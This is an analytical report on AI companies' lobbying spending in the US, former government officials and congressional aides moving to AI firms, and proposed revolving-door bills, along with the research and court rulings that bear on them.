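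Spending totals also depend on which companies are counted. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending at $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, but POGO Investigates' total leaves Meta out. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers 11 companies and their trade associations, and counts $20 million for the first quarter alone.

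Bloomberg measures revenue from AI lobbying, but its figures don't form a consistent series. Bloomberg Government put that revenue at almost $130 million for 2025, with a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. A June 2026 Bloomberg article, reposted by the lobbying firm Mehlman Consulting, gave more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the fourth-quarter record. The two analyses must have counted different things, so the difference between $37.2 million and $53 million doesn't measure one quarter's growth.

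### Former Biden officials at AI companies

For the tracker it launched on August 3, 2026, the Revolving Door Project searched for and counted former executive-branch employees of the Biden administration who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. Its researchers judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

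The list includes firms that depend heavily on AI and leaves out those that merely use it. It is still broad, covering chipmakers, lobbying groups, consulting firms with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI startups.

By August 10 the tracker had over 100 names. Two days later, the group wrote in its newsletter that it had counted 22 people at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government. That adds up to 48, so more than half of the former officials work elsewhere.

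The jobs vary a great deal:

- Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Defense Department official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government.
- Benjamin Schwartz led the national security division of the Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office, which funds chip manufacturing, and then joined OpenAI.
- Joel Meyer worked on the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now runs Anthropic's business with federal civilian agencies.
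- Steven Schram held several posts at the State Department and manages a child safety project at Meta.
- Jared Lang, a former policy adviser at Homeland Security, is a deployment strategist at Palantir.

For Mulligan and Meyer, the government is largely a customer, and Schram's and Lang's titles don't suggest lobbying at all. Anthropic's filings show only seven in-house lobbyists in the first half of 2026, so at least seven of its 14 Biden alumni were not among them. The number who weren't lobbyists is probably higher, because some of the seven lobbyists came from Congress. Former officials who don't lobby can still advise the lobbyists or help win a contract, and they could return to government later, which is the group's main worry.

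The tracker also has no comparison group. Its researchers don't say how many senior Biden officials there were, or how many went to banks, law firms or universities, so readers can't tell whether AI companies hired an unusual share of them. There is no matching count for the first Trump administration either. When an administration ends, its appointees all need new jobs at once, and in January 2025 AI companies were growing fast. The Revolving Door Project concedes that some officials who had planned to stay in government may have been pushed out, but finds it "revealing" that they chose AI companies when other jobs were available. Readers can't judge that claim without knowing where the officials' colleagues went.

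For the same reason, OpenAI's 22 and Meta's 9 don't show that OpenAI is more inclined to hire former officials. The companies differ in size and in how many people they were hiring. The researchers may also have missed people who have no public biography, and they hope to find more through public-records requests. The tracker is more useful as a list of names to look up than as a measure of how often people move between government and AI companies.

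### Former congressional aides

Neither count shows how many congressional aides have gone to AI companies. Public Citizen didn't total up lobbyists' past jobs, and the Revolving Door Project's tracker covers only the executive branch.

OpenSecrets reported in its newsletter *Behind the AI boom* (2025) that 53% of lobbyists for the electric manufacturing and equipment sector had gone through the revolving door. The sector includes Microsoft and Oracle but is much wider than AI. The 53% combines former congressional staff with former agency employees, and the newsletter gives no figure for other industries, so readers can't tell whether 53% is high. OpenSecrets also described OpenAI's growth from three lobbyists in 2023 to 18 in 2024 as "nearly seven-fold", but it is sixfold.

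A reader can make this count by hand for a single company. Filings and work histories show that at least four of Anthropic's seven in-house lobbyists, or 57%, had worked in Congress. That sample is far too small to compare with OpenSecrets' 53%, but repeating the count for every AI company, including the outside firms they hire, would give the missing industry-wide share.

Even that number would leave out some prominent people. Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema and former Representative Garret Graves co-chair the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group announced in November 2025 whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google. When Tanglis and O'Grady published their report three months later, the coalition had not appeared in any lobbying disclosure. They also describe Rich Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose consulting firm represents data-center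 companies before PJM, the operator of the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states. That work doesn't show up in lobbying data either.

### Questions to ask of a number

- Does "lobbyists" mean people or lobbyist–client pairs?
- Which words did the researchers search for, and did they use the same ones for every year?
- What is the percentage a share of, and in which year does the growth start?
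- Does a spending total count outside firms' fees twice?
- For staff moves, which branch of government and which administration does the count cover, and how did the researchers find the names?
- How many of the people counted lobby in their new jobs?
- What would the same method find for another industry or another administration?

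## Proposals to tighten the rules, and whether they would work

No federal AI bill of 2025 or 2026 appears to contain a revolving-door rule specific to AI. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office describes a new cabinet-level AI agency but no limit on where its staff could work after leaving. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have released a draft federal framework for AI. Semafor's account of it mentions safety audits, whistleblower protections and a three-year block on some state AI laws, but no post-employment rule.

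Congress could write such a rule for a single industry. H.R. 7214, which Representative Josh Harder introduced in January 2026, would restrict lobbying by former state utility regulators and bar them for two years from jobs related to their old cases, according to Congress.wiki. For AI, the current proposals are general ethics bills and a few watchdog recommendations. Bills that haven't passed both chambers by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

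### Longer bans

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Close the Revolving Door Act of 2025 (S. 1850) in May 2025. It would permanently ban former Members from lobbying Congress and lengthen the cooling-off period for staff from one year to six. A House bill of the same name, H.R. 3554, was introduced the same day. Both were still in committee in mid-2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* and PolicySoup's *H.R. 3554 (119th) Bill Overview*.

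Rep. Joe Neguse's office (2025) overstated the effect on House staff when it announced the House version and said it would stop senior staff from lobbying Congress for six years. The Senate text only replaces "1 year" with "6 years" in the existing provisions, so the $130,500 pay threshold and the House's short list of prohibited contacts would both remain. A House committee staff director earning $165,000 would have to wait six years to lobby their old committee but could lobby the whole Senate immediately.

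Two bipartisan bills would restrict lobbying by former Members of Congress but not by former congressional staff. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Rick Scott introduced the BLAST Act on May 14, 2026 (Warren's office, 2026), and Rep. Barry Moore's office (2026) announced a House version in June. The act would ban former Members for life from registering as lobbyists or making lobbying contacts with Congress. According to a summary from Warren's office, the ban would apply only to people who leave office after the act becomes law, so it wouldn't affect former Senator Kyrsten Sinema's work for the AI Infrastructure Coalition.

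The other bill is H.R. 8544, the Promoting the Unbiased Role of Employees in the Executive Act, which Representatives Ashley Hinson and Jared Golden introduced on April 28, 2026. It would extend the one-year ban on senior executive officials and the two-year ban on the most senior officials to five years each. It would also permanently bar these officials from helping a foreign government, or any entity under a foreign government's "influence", to lobby the United States. The word "influence" is vague enough that an AI company with a foreign state fund among its investors might want legal advice before hiring one of these officials. The bill was in the House Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup. It too applies only to future departures, so it would not affect the Biden officials already at OpenAI and Anthropic.

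Neither bill covers congressional staff, the largest group of former officials who go on to lobby. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* cites a count of 4,733 former officials who appeared in lobbying reports between 1998 and 2014. About 78% had been congressional staff, 14% came from the executive branch and 7.5% were former Members of Congress.

The two measures that have passed a chamber are even narrower, and both concern foreign influence. The CLEAR Path Act, which the Senate passed in April 2026, would bar future Senate-confirmed officials from ever representing or advising the governments of certain "countries of concern" in their lobbying, though the restriction expires after five years. S. 865, which the Senate passed in December 2025, would require lobbyists to state in their registrations whether they are exempt from the foreign-agents law. Neither bill would affect an ordinary move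 to an American AI company.

### Counting advice as lobbying

Representative Delia Ramirez's Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act (H.R. 7231), from January 2026, would lower the share of working time that requires someone to be listed as a lobbyist from 20% to 10%. A policy lead who spends 15% of their time on lobbying would then appear in their company's lobbying reports.

The bill would also count a colleague's lobbying contact as an adviser's own if the adviser is paid, has authority to direct or substantially influence the contact, and knows that it took place. A strategist who sends the chief executive to see a committee chair would probably meet this test, but a junior employee who only writes a memo for the meeting probably wouldn't, because they have no authority over it.

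The bill would reduce shadow lobbying, meaning lobbying that never appears in filings, but wouldn't make any of it illegal. It amends the LDA but not the criminal statute, so a former aide in a cooling-off period could still advise colleagues full time. The company would also still estimate the hours itself. As of June 2026, the bill was in the House Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup.

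### Listing former aides and limiting their return

A less noticed part of Bennet's bill would supply much of the information that watchdogs lack. Every incorporated organization with more than three registered lobbyists would have to file a yearly list of the former Members and congressional staff on its payroll, including contractors and paid consultants. Former staff go on the list if they meet any one of these tests:

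- They earned at least $100,000 in any one year in Congress.
- They worked there for at least four years in total.
- They ever held a title containing a listed term, such as "Counsel", "Legislative Director" or "Press Secretary".

The organization would have to describe each person's current job, whether or not it involves lobbying. Anthropic, which had seven in-house lobbyists in early 2026, would have to file. The combined lists would show how many former aides work at the larger AI companies, a number that neither Public Citizen nor the Revolving Door Project has. A startup with three lobbyists would be exempt, and the lists would omit people who had worked only in the executive branch.

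The U.S. Attorney's Office in Washington would receive a copy of each list to check for unreported lobbying. The office has one full-time coordinator for lobbying cases, and the bill would give it no new money. The bill would, however, raise the maximum civil fine under the LDA to $500,000. Notices of job negotiations would stay confidential.

Bennet's bill would also restrict moves from lobbying to congressional staff jobs. A registered lobbyist who has had substantial lobbying contact with a Member or committee could not work for that Member or committee until six years after giving up lobbying, unless the chamber's ethics committee granted a waiver.

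The Revolving Door Project wants something similar for the executive branch, but as a choice by the next Democratic president rather than a law. It urges a future administration not to appoint "high-level revolvers from AI industry firms", especially to jobs in AI policy or procurement. This is the most AI-specific of the proposals, but it sets no fixed period and doesn't define "high-level". It also has an obvious drawback, since people who have worked inside a frontier AI company know things about the technology that a regulator needs.

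### Giving Congress its own experts

If companies gain influence because Congress knows too little, one remedy is to make Congress less dependent on them. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project (2026) calls for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, a nonpartisan body that advised lawmakers on new technology until Newt Gingrich's House majority closed it in 1995.

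Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, that no House Member appeared to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI, though Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire a fellow to do so. Most technical knowledge comes from committee staff, and the majority party hires most of them, so an election that changes the majority can remove much of that knowledge.

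Better pay might keep such people longer, but it would also bring some of them under the cooling-off rules. An aide whose salary rises from $90,000 to $131,000 becomes subject to the ban. That might be a good result, though some aides would see it as a reason to refuse the raise.

### What would change for a House aide on $90,000

Under current law, a House legislative aide who leaves a $90,000 job to join an AI company's policy team may immediately lobby anyone in Congress, including their former boss.

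| Proposal | What the aide may do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Close the Revolving Door Act: six-year ban | No change, because the aide earned less than $130,500 | No change |
| Close the Revolving Door Act: limit on hiring lobbyists | If the aide registers and lobbies the old office substantially, no return to that office for six years after lobbying ends | No change |
| Close the Revolving Door Act: employer's list | No change | The aide's name and new job, if the aide served four years or held a listed title |
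| BLAST Act and H.R. 8544 | No change | No change |
| Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act | No change | The aide's name in quarterly reports once lobbying takes 10% of working time |
| Revolving Door Project's appointment policy | No change now, but possibly no senior executive-branch job later | No change |
| New Office of Technology Assessment | No change | No change |

None of these proposals would stop the aide from calling the former boss on the first day. A House version of Senate Rule XXXVII would, because that rule also covers staff paid less than the threshold, but none of the bills includes one.

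### Evidence that connections are worth money

The case for any ban depends on former aides selling access and not only expertise. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by tracking what happened to the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a Senator when that Senator left office. The Senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about committee procedure, so a sudden fall in revenue should reflect the lost connection.

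Former aides' revenue fell by 24% when their Senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for more senior Senators. Senators might leave when their influence is already fading, which would hurt their former aides anyway. But the 2010 version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), found that the fall did not match earlier trends and also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures.

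The other 76% isn't necessarily payment for expertise, since a former aide usually knows more than one Senator. The study also measures what clients pay, not whether they get the laws they want. Still, it is strong evidence that clients pay for access, and that they keep paying for it as long as the old boss stays in office. A one-year ban delays those payments, while a six-year ban would last a full Senate term, by the end of which many former bosses will have left office.

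### Evidence on cooling-off periods

In *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door*, Drutman and Cain (2013) used staff records from 2001 to 2011 to test the effect of the 2007 reform's ban. Their difference-in-differences design compared changes among staff who earned at least 75% of a Member's salary, and so faced the ban, with changes among those who earned between 60% and 75%. After the reform, the share who became lobbyists within a year fell more in the group that faced the ban.

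The decline was much more notable in the Senate, where the ban covers the whole chamber, and was strongest among Senate committee staff. This suggests that a ban's breadth matters, but Bennet's bill would not broaden the House's ban.

There are two reasons to discount the result. In an earlier draft, whose abstract Election Law Blog reproduced, the authors found a much smaller effect on whether staff *ever* became lobbyists, which means much of the effect was delay. They also found that demand rose for well-paid Senate committee staff just below the threshold. If lobbying firms hired those people instead, the gap between the two groups would widen even though as many aides as before became lobbyists.

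Drutman and Cain also had to assume that staff didn't move themselves between the two groups. Wirsching tested this assumption with data on all full-time congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that staff did move. After the reform, salaries bunched just below the threshold, especially among committee and Senate staff, whose connections lobbying firms value most. One senior staffer told Wirsching about a colleague who turned down a raise, saying "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban."

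Moving below the pay threshold seems to have helped aides who went into lobbying. It was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in an aide's chance of becoming a lobbyist straight after leaving, compared with an average of 1.5% a year. Aides who moved below the threshold also brought in more revenue in their first year as lobbyists than former staff under the ban. Part of the two-point rise may reflect aides who had already decided to lobby and arranged their pay accordingly, which is still a way of avoiding the rule.

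This is a problem for a longer ban with the same threshold. Under Bennet's bill, an aide earning $129,000 who accepted a $3,000 raise could become subject to a six-year restriction, so more aides would presumably decline. Years of service, which the bill also uses for its employer lists, would be a better test because an aide with four years in Congress couldn't avoid the restriction by declining a raise.

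Bans also do nothing about how aides behave before they leave. Shepherd and You (2020) found in *Exit Strategy* that Members who employed future lobbyists sponsored more bills on health and commerce, the subjects lobbying clients care about most, and gave lobbying firms more access. These are associations, which could arise because ambitious aides are better at their jobs. Members with such aides were also more productive legislators, so the prospect of a lobbying job may partly benefit Congress. If aides' behavior before they leave is a problem, earlier disclosure of job talks would address it more directly than a longer ban.

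### Would bans keep good people out of government?

The best evidence for this objection concerns state legislators. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) compared states that adopted revolving-door laws at different times. They found that fewer new candidates ran once a law was in place, and that the drop was particularly strong among independents and moderates. Incumbents were also less likely to leave, which produced more uncontested elections.

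That should worry supporters of a lifetime ban on Members, since state bans generally last two years or less. It is less relevant to aides, who don't run for office and could still take jobs at AI companies under the federal rules, which would limit only some of their contacts. The study doesn't show that the laws do more harm than good. A Cato Institute research brief on the study notes that such laws may also reduce the influence of private interests on policy, which the study didn't measure.

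### Would they survive in court?

In 2018, Missouri voters banned state legislators and their staff from paid lobbying for two years after leaving. In *Miller v. Ziegler* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that the ban violated the First Amendment as applied to three plaintiffs: a former legislator, the company that wanted to hire him, and a committee-records specialist who hoped to become a lobbyist. The state may still apply the ban to other people, as Holtzman Vogel's *In Compliance* (2024) explains, though they could now bring the same challenge.

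The judges treated lobbying as core political speech and applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to prove that its law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Missouri proved neither. Preventing the exchange of money for political favors would have been a compelling interest, but the state admitted that it had no evidence of this among former legislators or staff who became lobbyists. Limiting "access and influence" was not a permissible aim.

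On the second count, the court said a shorter ban might have been enough, citing North Carolina's six months and New Mexico's one year. It also asked why the ban treated a records specialist like a legislator, and why it covered lobbying of executive and local officials, with whom such a person would have no special influence.

The decision doesn't bind courts in Washington, D.C., and the federal staff ban is narrower than Missouri's in some ways. It covers only better-paid staff, and they can still lobby the executive branch and advise other lobbyists. Congress could also build a better record, starting with the case of former Representative Robert Ney. But a six-year ban would be hard to defend before a court that doubted a two-year ban, and a lifetime ban would be even harder to defend.

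The court's reasoning also weakens the most persuasive research evidence for bans. The 24% fall in revenue shows that clients pay for access, but the Eighth Circuit does not consider access to be corruption. The court applies a less demanding test to disclosure rules, because they burden speech without preventing it. The employer lists in Bennet's bill and the 10% threshold in Ramirez's would therefore be easier to defend than a longer ban.
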